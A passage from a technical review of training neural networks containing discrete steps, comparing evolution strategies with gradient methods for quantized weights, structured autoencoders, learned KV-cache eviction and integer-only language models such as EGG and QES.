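and multiplies $v$ by the measured slope of the loss. If the straight-through direction really lowers the loss, the two scores differ and the weights move along it. If the direction is useless, it contributes almost nothing to the difference. Even at $\beta = 0.999$ the random part is nearly three times as long as the straight-through part in the small network, because it has thousands of entries.

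On the small classifier, FOGZO with a single pair per step beat straight-through training but needed two extra forward passes. It reached the same loss as the purely score-based method with 796 times less computation.

The gains on larger networks depend on how good the quantization already is. For a small image transformer with 2-bit weights and one fixed rounding step for all layers, *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* reports that FOGZO raised accuracy from 62.7% to 70.1% on 100 classes of photographs. With a stronger and widely used method, in which each layer learns its own rounding step, straight-through training alone reached 72.8% and FOGZO 72.9%, well within the variation between runs. On a convolutional network with 1,000 classes, FOGZO was slightly less accurate than straight-through training, at 66.1% against 66.5%.

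FOGZO also helped slightly when both methods had the same training time, lowering perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 38.25 to 37.93 in a small language model with 2-bit weights. That run used only straight-through gradients for the first 70% of training, so scores seem more useful for correcting a straight-through gradient than for replacing it.

Lenc and colleagues instead used gradients to train the differentiable weights and an evolution strategy only for the on-off masks that determine which weights the network keeps. They thought an evolution strategy could train the differentiable weights too, but considered this computationally impractical.

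### Choosing a whole tree or graph

Straight-through and relaxed versions of a hard operation are easy to write for rounding, but much harder when a network has to choose an entire structure. Berliner, Rotman and colleagues studied this case in *Learning Discrete Structured Variational Auto-Encoder using Natural Evolution Strategies* (2022). A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an input into a hidden code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from that code. In their models, the code is a tree. The encoder scores every possible edge, random noise perturbs the scores, and a standard algorithm finds the tree with the highest total score.

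A softmax over all trees is impractical, because even 10 points can be joined into $10^8$ different trees. Researchers have instead designed relaxations for particular structures. An evolution strategy needs neither, since it only runs the tree-finding algorithm and measures the resulting loss.

In the first experiment, the model observed 10 moving objects and had to infer which ones influenced each other. Berliner and colleagues used 600 offspring per update and $\sigma = 0.01$. The table shows how well each method recovered the true edges (100 is perfect) and a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data (higher is better).

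| Method | Edge recovery (F1) | Likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, averaging over several samples | 42 ± 1 | −2230 ± 20 |
| REINFORCE with two learned baselines (NVIL) | 83 ± 20 | −1570 ± 300 |
| Specialized relaxation | 91 ± 3 | −1080 ± 110 |
| Natural evolution strategy | 92 ± 0.2 | −1117 ± 45 |

The evolution strategy matched the relaxation and varied less between runs. It also did far better than most versions of REINFORCE, which sample the tree instead of the weights. Giving REINFORCE 400 samples per data point, which made the amount of computation similar, did not help. When the code could be any nine edges instead of a tree, all the methods did poorly, with edge recovery between 39 and 44.

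The second experiment trained models to find the grammatical structure of sentences in Galician, Indonesian and Russian. Each model first learned from labelled sentences in one domain, such as news, and then from unlabelled sentences in another. The evolution strategy, now with 400 offspring, was within 0.6 percentage points of two specialized gradient methods in all 12 comparisons and ahead in nine of them. The differences are too small to show that it was better, but it needed no gradient method designed for parse trees.

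Berliner and colleagues also report that their method's running time grows more slowly with sentence length than that of the specialized methods. They measured this with only four offspring, one per GPU, while the parsing experiment used 400. The slower growth should hold with more offspring, but the actual times would be much longer.

Larger networks needed few additional offspring. To match the relaxation, a model with 25,000 weights needed 60 offspring and one with 800,000 weights needed 100. The target changed with model size, because the relaxation's own results got worse for the largest models. Even so, 100 offspring gave nearly the same likelihood bound at 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 weights. This fits the argument that the effective dimension of a problem matters more than the number of weights.

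The paper also proves that the method converges when the loss has jumps. Earlier guarantees required the loss to be Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the weights can cause only a proportionally small change in the loss, which a jump violates. Berliner and colleagues assume only that the loss lies between 0 and some maximum $M$ and is continuous almost everywhere. With $d$ weights, $T$ steps and a suitable learning rate, the gradient of the smoothed objective $J$ then satisfies

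$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\nabla J(\mu_t)\rVert^2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2dM^4}{T\sigma^4}}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as training continues, so the search must come arbitrarily close to a point where the smoothed objective is flat. Such a point need not be a good solution, or even a flat point of the original loss. The proof also assumes exact gradients of $J$, whereas the algorithm estimates them from a few hundred offspring. The bound is very loose at realistic settings. With 100,000 weights, $M = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, it guarantees an average squared gradient below 1 only after $2\times10^{13}$ steps.

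## Hard memory decisions in working systems

Those experiments mostly used small networks, and researchers chose many of the hard operations to test a training method. Engineers working with language models have a practical need for a hard decision, choosing which entries to delete from the KV cache when it grows too large.

For each new token, an attention layer compares the token's query with every stored key and gives entry $j$ the weight

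$$a_j = \frac{e^{\ell_j}}{\sum_m e^{\ell_m}},$$

where $\ell_j$ measures how well the key matches the query. The layer's output is the weighted average of the stored values. Deleting an entry removes its weight and shares it among the rest. If three entries have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, deleting the second leaves 0.875 and 0.125. There is no such thing as a partial deletion, and a deleted entry does not come back.

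The effect of a deletion may also appear much later. In *State Space Attention*, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) give the example of a passage that the model first needs at step 101. A good policy has to keep the passage until then without having seen the question. If the policy drops it at step 40, the mistake shows up 61 steps later, in a computation that no longer contains the passage.

Past attention is an imperfect guide to which cache entries to evict. Gu, Yang and colleagues point out in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) that it measures relevance to earlier queries, whereas eviction should remove whatever the remaining entries can replace. Later tokens' entries absorb much of what earlier ones contained, but a password mentioned once may exist only in its original entry. Geh and Israel prove in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) that the eviction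 problem is computationally hard, so a better training method cannot remove all the difficulty.

An evolution strategy scores each offspring after the whole task is over, so it doesn't need to trace the delayed effect of a deletion. But that single score covers every deletion made along the way and doesn't show which one mattered.

Researchers have used evolution to train memory systems on these grounds for some time. The neural Turing machine of 2014 gave a network an external memory and read and wrote a little at every location at once, which made it trainable by gradient descent. In 2016, Greve, Jacobsen and Risi introduced an evolvable version that avoided accessing the whole memory at each step. It solved a simple copying task and a maze task in which an agent had to remember where the reward was. Its controllers were tiny and were trained with an older evolutionary method than those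 covered in this report.

### Neural Attention Memory Models

The best-known recent system is the Neural Attention Memory Model (NAMM). *An Evolved Universal Transformer Memory* (Cetin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) attaches it to Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The language model stays fixed, and every 512 tokens a small added network selects which tokens to keep in each layer's cache.

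The system collects the attention that each cached token received from the latest 512 queries. It then applies a short-time Fourier transform, using a 32-query window that moves 16 queries at a time, to measure the strength of 17 frequencies in this record. Steady attention appears at the lowest frequency and fluctuating attention at higher ones. The system keeps the strength of each frequency but discards its timing, so two tokens that receive attention equally often, but from different queries, can look identical.

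This produces 32 snapshots per token. A moving average compresses them into a single set of 17 numbers and adds the average from earlier rounds. Each step back multiplies a snapshot's weight by $0.99^{16}$, or about 0.85. The system then appends eight numbers that encode the token's age.

The next step compares tokens with each other. In a language model's ordinary attention, each token attends to older ones. The NAMM instead uses what Cetin and colleagues call backward attention, in which each cached token attends only to newer ones. If a phrase occurs twice, the newer copy can lower the older one's score, but not the reverse. The network can therefore learn to drop duplicates without the risk of dropping every copy.

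A final linear layer gives each token a score $s_i$, and the system deletes every token with $s_i < 0$. The cache size therefore depends on the scores instead of being fixed in advance.

All layers share one copy of the network, so it has just over 4,000 weights in total, few enough for an evolution strategy to search well. Its inputs are attention values and ages, which exist in any transformer, so the same network can run on models it wasn't trained on.

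### Training on three tasks

Cetin and colleagues trained the network with CMA-ES, using 32 offspring per generation and 64 prompts per task. The tasks came from LongBench, a collection of 21 tests of long-text understanding in English and Chinese. Training began with one task and added the others later:

| Phase | Task added | Generations | Time per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PassageRetrieval-en (find the passage that matches a summary) | 300 | 27 minutes |
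| 2 | DuReader (answer questions in Chinese) | 250 | 67 minutes |
| 3 | NarrativeQA (answer questions about stories) | 120 | 164 minutes |

That adds up to 21,440 candidate evaluations and about 31 days on eight H100 GPUs. The fitness function could use each task's own metric, such as the share of exactly correct answers.

Adding tasks gradually helped the network generalize. Cetin and colleagues also trained a new network on the first two tasks together for 360 generations. On those tasks, it reached 1.57 times the performance of the full cache, compared with 1.41 for the phased version. But it overfit them despite having only 4,000 weights, scoring 0.98 on the LongBench tasks it had not trained on, while the phased version scored 1.04.

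The table shows the final network's results. Cetin and colleagues trained it only with Llama 3 8B, so the models in the last three rows were not used in training.

| Test | Full cache | NAMM | Share of cache kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench, Llama 3 8B | 28.86 | 29.33 | 83% |
| InfiniteBench, Llama 3 8B | 1.05 | 11.00 | 40% |
| ChouBun (Japanese), Llama 3 8B | 21.21 | 24.44 | 82% |
| LongBench, Llama 3 70B | 35.22 | 34.70 | 83% |
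| Long videos, Llava Next Video 7B | 43.84 | 44.38 | 72% |
| Simulated robots, Decision Transformer | 29.04 | 31.73 | 81% |

The paper gives two different figures for how much of the LongBench cache the NAMM keeps. In the summary, the cache shrinks from 32,768 entries to 8,155, which would mean keeping 25%. In the detailed results, it shrinks from 10,107 to 8,409, which means keeping 83%. The second figure is fairer because 32,768 is the longest input the model accepts, and LongBench prompts average far fewer tokens. The running times also suggest a modest saving. On LongBench prompts of average length, the NAMM took 3.97 seconds per example, compared with 4.00 for the full cache. On the longest prompts, it took 13.6 seconds instead of 15.5.

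Transfer to other models is the most surprising result, although it was less reliable than it appears from the table. On Llama 3 70B, the network from the end of phase 2 scored 25.20, ten points below the full cache, while the networks from phases 1 and 3 scored within about a point of the full cache. The phase 2 network's LongBench score on the 8B model did not predict this drop. For the video model, the researchers also had to shift the deletion threshold to get a cache size comparable with other methods.

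### Where the LongBench gain comes from

The whole improvement on LongBench comes from one task, PassageRetrieval-en, where the score rose from 12.18 to 27.55. *LongBench* (2023) lists it as a synthetic task with 200 examples. It was the first task used in training and the only one used in all three phases. The table separates it from the other tasks and includes H2O, a hand-written rule that keeps the tokens with the most accumulated attention.

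| LongBench tasks | Full cache | NAMM | H2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 28.86 | 29.33 | 28.37 |
| PassageRetrieval-en | 12.18 | 27.55 | 9.93 |
| The other 20 | 29.70 | 29.42 | 29.30 |
| The 18 not used in training | 30.98 | 31.04 | 30.59 |
| Average cache entries | 10,107 | 8,409 | 6,662 |

Outside the retrieval task, the evolved network did slightly worse than the full cache and about as well as H2O, which kept fewer entries. The small loss on the 20 tasks comes from the other two training tasks. The score fell from 25.86 to 20.58 on DuReader and from 10.38 to 9.14 on NarrativeQA.

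The fitness function probably explains why training made two of the three training tasks worse. It divides each score by the full-cache score on the same prompts and averages the ratios. The retrieval task started with a low score, so it had the most room for relative improvement. The ratios of 2.26, 0.80 and 0.88 average 1.31, so the fitness function registered a large overall gain despite the two losses.

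Averaging ratios also inflates the reported gain of 7% on the 18 tasks not used in training. On PassageCount, the score went from 1.48 to 3.04 out of 100, which counts as a gain of 105%. The average gain on the other 17 tasks is about 1.5%.

The improvement on InfiniteBench is much larger, but the baseline model had largely stopped working. Prompts there average nearly 200,000 tokens. Llama 3 8B was built for 8,192, and Cetin and colleagues stretched this to 32,768 without retraining and cut the middle out of anything longer. With its full cache, the model often repeated itself and scored 0 on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing. With the NAMM it scored 36.24 on those questions, and this increase accounts for a third of the total gain. Removing tokens seems able to recover some performance on inputs far longer than a model was designed for. Hand-written rules did not achieve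 this, since the best of the three scored 1.63. The result is weaker evidence about models that handle long inputs properly.

The NAMM, too, does poorly when information is needed only much later. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, a model reads one important fact followed by a long stretch of unrelated text, and then has to recall the fact. On prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, the NAMM scored 9.00 out of 10, about the same as the full cache's 8.87. Between 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, it scored 4.80, compared with 7.53 for the full cache.

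Cetin and colleagues trace this to the moving average. Nothing refers to the fact while the model reads the filler, so after 512 tokens the average has shrunk the fact's attention history to about 0.6% of its original strength. Raising the coefficient from $0.99^{16}$ to $0.9999^{16}$ keeps 95% over the same stretch, and this change alone raised the score to 5.33 without retraining. Evolution could only choose among policies that relied on the original inputs, which no longer contained the evidence.

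### Evolving cache budgets

A smaller and safer use of evolution is to search only for how much memory each layer should get and let an existing rule choose the tokens. *EvolKV* (Yu and Chai, 2025) does this with CMA-ES while keeping the language model fixed. The rule is SnapKV, which picks tokens based on the attention of the most recent queries. The search adjusts the budgets of eight layers at a time, from the bottom of the model to the top, with ten candidates per generation.

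Each set of budgets $S$ gets the fitness

$$f(S)\,\big(1 + 0.3\,C(S)\big),$$

where $f$ is the task score and $C$ is 1 when the average budget equals the target. At twice the target, $C$ falls to 0, so an oversized cache has to raise the task score by 30% to compete. At half the target $C$ is 0.9, which means that the formula mildly discourages saving more memory than required.

Yu and Chai tuned the budgets on only 30 examples from NarrativeQA, with a target of 128 entries per layer. They then tested Mistral 7B on 16 LongBench tasks:

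| Average entries per layer | SnapKV, equal budgets | PyramidKV, shrinking budgets | EvolKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 35.37 | 36.11 | 36.64 |
| 256 | 38.95 | 38.70 | 39.10 |
| 512 | 40.61 | 40.26 | 41.32 |

The full cache scored 42.84. EvolKV has the best average in every row, but it leads the better of the two rules by just 0.15 to 0.7 points. Yu and Chai report larger gains elsewhere, including up to 7 percentage points on grade-school maths problems. The method is easy to try because it has few numbers to tune. The results don't show whether evolution can learn the harder part, choosing the tokens.

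### Soft deletion during training

Sakana AI, the company where Cetin and colleagues developed the NAMM, argues that all-or-nothing decisions about each token make gradient-based training "unsuitable". Several groups have nonetheless used gradients to train models to evict tokens, most by relaxing the decisions into continuous ones.

*Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (Łańcucki, Staniszewski and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dynamic Memory Sparsification (DMS). During training, each token gets a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 from a noisy sigmoid, the two-option version of the Gumbel-softmax. The model lowers the token's match scores by an amount that grows with $\alpha$ instead of deleting the token, so the loss stays differentiable with respect to $\alpha$. Training starts with $\alpha$ near 0, where match scores barely change, and an extra loss term gradually pushes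 the average $\alpha$ towards the level that gives the desired compression. After training, the model rounds $\alpha$ to 0 or 1.

DMS also waits 256 tokens between deciding to delete an entry and deleting it, so that later tokens can absorb its content. Łańcucki and colleagues found that accuracy dropped quickly without this delay. With it, about 1,000 training steps were enough to shrink the cache eightfold. A smaller cache lets a model reason for longer or along more parallel lines with the same resources. In comparisons that held resources equal, the largest model they tested, with 32 billion weights, gained an average of 9.1 points on AIME 2024, a maths competition.

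Relaxation can also fail completely, and Gu and colleagues explain one way in which this happens. Suppose each entry has a soft gate $g_j$ that scales its attention weight, and the layer then rescales the weights to sum to 1:

$$a_j^{(g)} = \frac{a_j\,g_j}{\sum_m a_m\,g_m}.$$

If every gate is 0.5, the factor cancels and attention is unchanged. The language model learned with full attention, so its training loss is lowest when the gates are nearly equal. Training therefore converges smoothly on gates that give no useful ranking of the cache entries, and when the system later has to delete three quarters of the cache, its choices are close to arbitrary.

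They fixed this in stages, using a model with 0.6 billion weights and training each version for 100 steps. RULER is a set of synthetic tests of retrieval and tracking in long texts.

| Version | RULER score |
|---|---|
| Soft gates trained to predict the next token | 4.33 |
| Fixed total for the gates of deletable entries | 44.86 |
| Full-cache model's predictions as the training target | 58.86 |
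| Budgets that differ between attention heads | 67.60 |
| No deletion | 70.01 |

The first fix keeps the gates of the earliest and most recent entries at 1 and makes all the others share a fixed total $\beta$:

$$g_j = \beta\,\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_m}}.$$

With 100 deletable entries and $\beta = 10$, each gate would be 0.1 if all were equal. Older text would then influence the model only weakly, so training can lower the loss by giving higher gate values to the entries that matter.

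The second fix trains the gates by comparing the gated model with the full-cache model, instead of using a next-token loss. A next-token loss also penalizes the gates for mistakes that the model makes with its full cache, which no choice of gates can repair. The comparison removes those mistakes from the training signal. The third fix addresses the same problem as EvolKV without a search, by giving more cache entries to heads that spread their attention widely. Shuffling the same budgets among the heads lowered the score to 57.14.

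On Qwen3-8B, the complete system scored 90.14 on RULER with 75% of the cache removed, 3.72 points lower than with the full cache. This version also stores compact averages of the deleted entries, so not all of its accuracy comes from better choices about which entries to keep.

The mismatch between soft training and hard deletion depends partly on the form of attention. In *Sigmoid Attention as a Better Substrate for Learned KV Cache Eviction*, Li (2026) tested models that weight each entry independently, so deleting one doesn't change the weights of the others. Small language models of this kind predicted negligibly worse after deleting entries, although they predicted worse than ordinary models even before deletion. Learned gates in ordinary attention did not consistently beat hand-written rules.

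Another approach avoids the hard step by training the scorer on a separate target. The whole text is available during training, so one can look up how much attention each entry receives later. *ForesightKV* (2026) trains on this future attention. *Learning to Evict from Key-Value Cache* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to rank the entries, with a reward based on the error at every possible cache size. Future attention is a better guide than past attention, but it is still a proxy for the model's answers.

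### Sampling the deletions

Policy gradients allow fully hard deletions during training. In Li, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Garbage Collection*, a language model with 1.5 billion weights learns to reason and to delete at the same time. After every 256 tokens it scores its cache in blocks of 32 tokens, using its own attention weights, and samples which blocks to keep. The probability of keeping the blocks $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_K$ in that order is

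$$p(\sigma) = \prod_{j=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_{\sigma_j}}}{\sum_{t\,\notin\,\{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{j-1}\}} e^{s_t}}.$$

Each factor is the chance of picking the next block from those that remain. With three equally scored blocks and room for two, every ordered pair has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. This probability is a smooth function of the scores, so REINFORCE applies.

The only feedback is whether the final answer is correct. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and when an attempt does better than its group's average, training makes both its words and its deletions more likely. This spreads one delayed reward over many decisions, as an evolution strategy does. Working with blocks instead of single tokens reduces the number of decisions that the reward is spread over.

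On Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle also used in the fine-tuning experiments with large noise, the model solved 49.6% of problems with its peak cache reduced by a factor of 2.4. The best hand-written rule solved 21.2%, but it ran on a model trained without deletions. A fairer comparison is a version trained with the same deletions but without the gradient for choosing them. That version solved 35.7%, so learning what to delete added about 14 points.

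### Replaying discarded text

Çakar and Pehlevan train eviction with a straight-through estimator and state explicitly what it misses. Their system, State Space Attention, splits text into chunks. The largest version has 400 million weights and can read 576 tokens at a time, made up of 34 stored chunks of 16 tokens, the previous chunk and the current one. When the memory is full, a scoring network compares each incoming chunk with all the stored chunks and deletes the lowest-scoring one. This network has 13.8 million weights, over 3,000 times as many as the NAMM.

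In the backward pass, the straight-through estimator gives each chunk $c$ an adjustable weight $\omega_c$. The derivative of the loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \log \omega_c} = \sum_{k \in c} \sum_q a_{qk}\,(v_k - o_q)\cdot d_q,$$

where $a_{qk}$ is the attention that query $q$ gives to token $k$, $v_k$ is the token's stored value, $o_q$ is the attention output and $d_q$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. If moving the output towards the chunk's values would lower the loss, the derivative is negative and the chunk earns credit. For a discarded chunk every $a_{qk}$ is zero, so the derivative is zero too, however badly the model needed the chunk.

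A procedure called recovery fills this gap. When the model gets a training example wrong, recovery reruns the example but forces one discarded chunk to stay in memory, so another must be dropped. If the answer is now right, a loss trains the scoring network to rank the restored chunk above the one that had replaced it. Backpropagation then adjusts the network's weights as usual.

Like an evolution strategy, recovery changes something, reruns the model and compares the results. But it changes only one known decision at a time, so any improvement is due to that decision.

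Çakar and Pehlevan removed parts of the training recipe to see which ones mattered. In their test, several named values were hidden in a long text and the model had to find a requested one. In each run, the model either learned to do this or stayed near 8% accuracy.

| Training recipe | Runs that learned |
|---|---|
| Full recipe, starting with soft deletion | 1 of 3 |
| Hard deletion from the start | 2 of 2 |
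| No straight-through gradient | 1 of 2, in part |
| No recovery | 0 of 2 |

No run succeeded with only straight-through gradients and soft deletion. There were too few runs to rank the other recipes, and training was unstable. One pilot reached 90% accuracy, but two reruns with the same settings and random seed ended near 30%.

The final model found the right value in 96.6% of texts with about 8,000 tokens. A standard model that attends to only the latest 576 tokens did so in 8.1%, and one with full attention in 99.9%. On RULER, the final model fell much further behind full attention, scoring 56.4 against 76.9. It was also worse at ordinary text prediction than all the standard models in the comparison, mostly because its memory filled up with old chunks and left little room for recent text.

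Some gradient methods don't need recovery. Çakar and Pehlevan also trained DMS on the same tasks with a comparable cache, and it found the right value in 95.4% of the long texts. Its RULER score was lower, at 50.8, but its text prediction was better. DMS has a storage advantage because each attention head picks its own tokens, and together the heads cover about 4,480 different ones. Dynamic Context Pruning, an older relaxation method, reached only 8.6% under the same training, so the details of the relaxation matter a lot.

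### Can backpropagation train eviction?

Gradient methods can train a network to choose which memory entries to keep, though Cetin and colleagues are right that backpropagation alone cannot train it to keep something it has deleted. These methods can obtain the missing information by keeping entries partly visible during training, sampling different deletions, rerunning failed examples or predicting future attention. Backpropagation can then use that information to train scoring networks far larger than a NAMM.

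These additions have drawbacks. Soft deletion must keep the whole text in memory during training and may learn gates that provide no ranking. Sampled deletions give noisy feedback, and replays multiply the number of forward passes. The NAMM's fitness directly rewards doing better than the full-cache model, while imitating that model does not. This difference may matter when the full cache is itself the problem, as on InfiniteBench.

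In published results, gradient methods have compressed the cache far more. Gu and colleagues removed 75% of it and Łańcucki and colleagues 87.5%, while the NAMM removed 17% on LongBench, with a gain confined to one task. These figures don't show which training method is better, because the systems use different language models and tests, and the NAMM's training did not reward saving memory. The NAMM's scoring network is differentiable up to the final threshold, so it should be possible to compare the methods directly by training the same 4,000 weights on the same three tasks, once by gradient descent with soft gates and once with CMA-ES.

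## Models designed with integer or discrete parts

The memory systems above place a discrete decision inside a network that is otherwise differentiable. A designer who trains from scores can also build a whole network out of steps that backpropagation cannot handle. This is most useful when those steps take little compute, as integer arithmetic does.

### Networks that compute through rounding error

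A neural network normally needs an activation function between its layers, because several linear layers in a row can compute only what a single linear layer can. This is true in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the usual 32-bit format, some software replaces any number smaller in magnitude than $m = 2^{-126}$ with zero. Adding $2.5m$ and $-1.6m$ then gives 0 instead of $0.9m$, and adding $m$ to the result gives $m$. Adding $-1.6m$ and $m$ first also gives 0, and adding $2.5m$ then gives $2.5m$. The exact sum is $1.9m$, so addition is not linear near this limit.

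In OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), Jakob Foerster used this rounding in place of an activation function. He built a network of three linear layers, scaled so that the values between them lay close to the limit. Backpropagation software ignores the rounding and treats the network as linear, and training it that way gave 92% accuracy on handwritten test digits. An evolution strategy scores the values the computer actually calculates, rounding included, so it could make use of the nonlinearity, and it reached 96.7%. Ordinary networks do better on this task (about 98% with rectifier gates in the early experiment by Bengio and colleagues), so accuracy is not a reason to use the method.

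### One layer of an integer language model

Foerster later worked with Sarkar and colleagues on EGGROLL, which applied the same idea to a language model called EGG (Evolved Generative GRU). Its weights are 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, and the GPU never converts anything to floating point during training. 8-bit integer multiplication is the fastest matrix operation on an H100, and integer circuits are simpler and use less energy than floating-point circuits.

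EGG is a recurrent network that reads text one character at a time and keeps a state of fixed size. Most current language models process a whole sequence in parallel, which avoids sending gradients back through every time step. Training without backpropagation largely removes this reason for avoiding recurrence. Sarkar and colleagues point out that most parallel models struggle to track a changing state, which older recurrent networks can do with a single layer.

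The basic operation in a layer is a scaled matrix multiplication. For an input $u$ with $n$ entries and a weight matrix $M$, it is

$$u \mathbin{@} M = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{uM}{16\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where the GPU adds up $uM$ in 32-bit integers and then converts the result back to 8 bits, cutting off anything beyond ±127. At EGG's width of 256 the divisor is also 256, so the division is just a shift by eight binary places. The starting weights have a standard deviation of 16, and the divisor keeps the outputs at about the same size as the inputs.

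Each layer first normalizes its input and passes it to a gated recurrent unit, which updates the state $s$. With biases $b_f$ and $b_h$, the calculation is

$$f = \mathrm{clip}(u \mathbin{@} W_f + s \mathbin{@} U_f + b_f), \qquad g = \frac{f + 127}{256},$$

$$\hat h = \mathrm{clip}(u \mathbin{@} W_h + (g \odot s) \mathbin{@} U_h + b_h), \qquad h = s + g \odot (\hat h - s).$$

The gate $g$ ranges from 0 to just under 1 and determines how far the state moves towards the candidate $\hat h$. If $f = 65$, the gate is 0.75, so a state of 20 with a candidate of 60 becomes 50. If $f = -127$, the gate is 0 and the state stays at 20. A standard gated unit uses a sigmoid for the gate and a hyperbolic tangent for the candidate, but EGG uses neither and keeps the values in range only by clipping.

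The layer adds the result to its input, clips the sum and normalizes again. It then multiplies by two more matrices, which widen the vector to 1,024 entries and narrow it back to 256, and adds that result too. Without clipping and rounding, these two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

Like clipping, the gate and the normalization are nonlinear. The gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and the normalization divides each value by the average size of all the values. A typical value starts out around 16, so clipping at 127 probably affects few values early in training.

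Division, exponentials and logarithms are awkward in integer arithmetic, so the program looks up their results in precomputed tables. The division table has about 17 million entries. The fitness is the log-likelihood of the next character, which the program also calculates from tables.

### How integer weights change

An 8-bit integer weight can't change by 0.01, so both the noise and the update need a different form. Sarkar and colleagues build rank-one noise from two integer vectors, and at their usual setting the noise has a standard deviation of exactly one integer step. The program adds the effect of the noise to the 32-bit sum before rounding, so an offspring can behave as if a weight of 12 were 12.4. Rounding the noise itself to whole steps would turn more than half of its entries into zeros.

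Each antithetic pair's score of +1, −1 or 0 then acts as a vote. For every weight, the program adds up the votes multiplied by the noise:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\, A_i B_i^\top,$$

where $F_i$ is the vote of pair $i$, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are its noise vectors. If an entry of $E$ exceeds a threshold in size, the matching weight moves one step in the direction of its sign. All other weights stay where they are.

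Suppose there are 10,000 pairs. If the votes were random, the entries of $E$ would have a standard deviation of $256\sqrt{10{,}000} = 25{,}600$, and a threshold of about 50,000 would let 5% of the weights change. A weight with a total of 60,000 would go up by one, and a weight with 40,000 would not change. Sarkar and colleagues reduce the share of weights that change over time, from nearly all at the start to about 40% after 100 updates and 6% after 1,000.

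The program discards a total that falls short of the threshold, and EGG has no momentum or high-precision copy of the weights in which weak evidence could build up between generations. It therefore depends on a large population to produce strong enough evidence within one generation. Communication takes very little bandwidth, since five votes fit in one byte. The results of a million offspring take up about 105 kilobytes, whatever the size of the model.

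### Pretraining from random integers

Sarkar and colleagues trained an EGG model with six layers, a width of 256 and about 4.9 million weights to predict characters in MiniPile, a collection of varied text. Each step used 16 sequences. They updated the weights after every 100 characters and carried the model's state over to the next 100. They repeated the training with populations from 2 to 1,048,576.

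The best run reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation in 32-bit floating point with the same batch size, reached 3.58. The largest population used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer, although it ran on a single GPU.

The comparison favors EGG because the transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and transformers usually train much better with Adam. Both losses are high, since good character-level models achieve well under 2 bits, while guessing all 256 byte values with equal probability would give 8. The two models differ in architecture, number format and training method, so the gap of 0.18 bits can't be attributed to evolution. Training EGG itself with straight-through gradients would be a more informative baseline.

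The small batch may have limited the performance of the largest population. In further runs with 4 to 1,024 sequences per step, the smallest batch that gave nearly the best loss was about 1/4,096 of the population size. By that ratio, a population of 65,536 needs 16 sequences and one of 1,048,576 needs 256. With only four sequences, populations of 262,144 and 1,048,576 performed almost equally well.

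The run is still a notable technical result because an evolution strategy stably trained a recurrent language model from random integers, without derivatives or floating-point weights.

### Repairing and fine-tuning quantized models

Most integer language models are made by rounding a floating-point model. Sarkar and colleagues rounded a 7-billion-weight version of RWKV-7, another recurrent language model, to 8 bits. They divided each channel of a weight matrix by its largest value and mapped the result to integers from −127 to 127. The rounded model could not solve any of the grade-school maths problems in the GSM8K set.

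They then used EGGROLL to train the rounded model to imitate the unrounded model. They gave it worked solutions and measured fitness by how closely its next-token predictions matched the unrounded model's. Adam turned the estimated gradients into proposed changes, and a weight moved by one step if its proposed change was unusually large for its matrix. Over training, the rounded model regained the ability to solve some of the problems, including ones it had not seen.

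This test is less demanding than the pretraining run because the original model already contained the answer. Eight-bit rounding normally does little harm, so the complete collapse suggests that the rounding method suited this model badly. A more careful method might have avoided much of the damage without any training.

Adam's two running averages also take four bytes of memory for each one-byte weight. *Quantized Evolution Strategies* (Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu, 2026) addresses this memory overhead with QES, a method that fine-tunes 4-bit and 8-bit models directly.

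QES makes offspring by rounding Gaussian noise up or down at random, so that the rounded noise is correct on average. The harder problem is the update. If the estimated change for a weight is 0.2 steps, rounding turns it into 0, and if the same thing happens in every generation, the weight never moves. QES carries the unused remainder $e$ forward:

$$u_t = \alpha \hat g_t + \gamma e_{t-1}, \qquad \Delta W_t = \mathrm{round}(u_t), \qquad e_t = u_t - \Delta W_t,$$

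where $\hat g_t$ is the estimated gradient, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is a decay factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a steady push of 0.2, $u$ is 0.2, then 0.38, then 0.542. In the third generation, the weight moves by one step and carries forward −0.458.

Storing the remainders at 16 bits would take four times as much memory as the 4-bit weights. QES instead keeps only the random seeds and scores of the last 50 generations and recalculates the remainders from them at each update, which takes less memory but more computation.

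Xu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown with two Qwen2.5 models. They compared it with QuZO, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed for fine-tuning with 4-bit or 8-bit forward passes. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model size and format | Before tuning | QuZO | QES | QES with stored remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, 4-bit | 3.50 | 5.25 | 16.00 | 18.05 |
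| 1.5 billion, 8-bit | 4.20 | 4.50 | 26.35 | 22.10 |
| 1.5 billion, 8-bit activations too | 4.20 | 4.20 | 15.35 | 15.25 |
| 3 billion, 4-bit | 2.80 | 14.25 | 31.85 | 33.50 |
| 3 billion, 8-bit | 4.50 | 15.85 | 37.40 | 33.30 |
| 3 billion, 8-bit activations too | 8.20 | 10.75 | 21.35 | 31.70 |

QES scored more than 10 points higher than QuZO in every row. Recalculating the remainders lowered the score by 10 points in the last row but raised it by about 4 in both 8-bit rows, so results probably vary a lot between runs.

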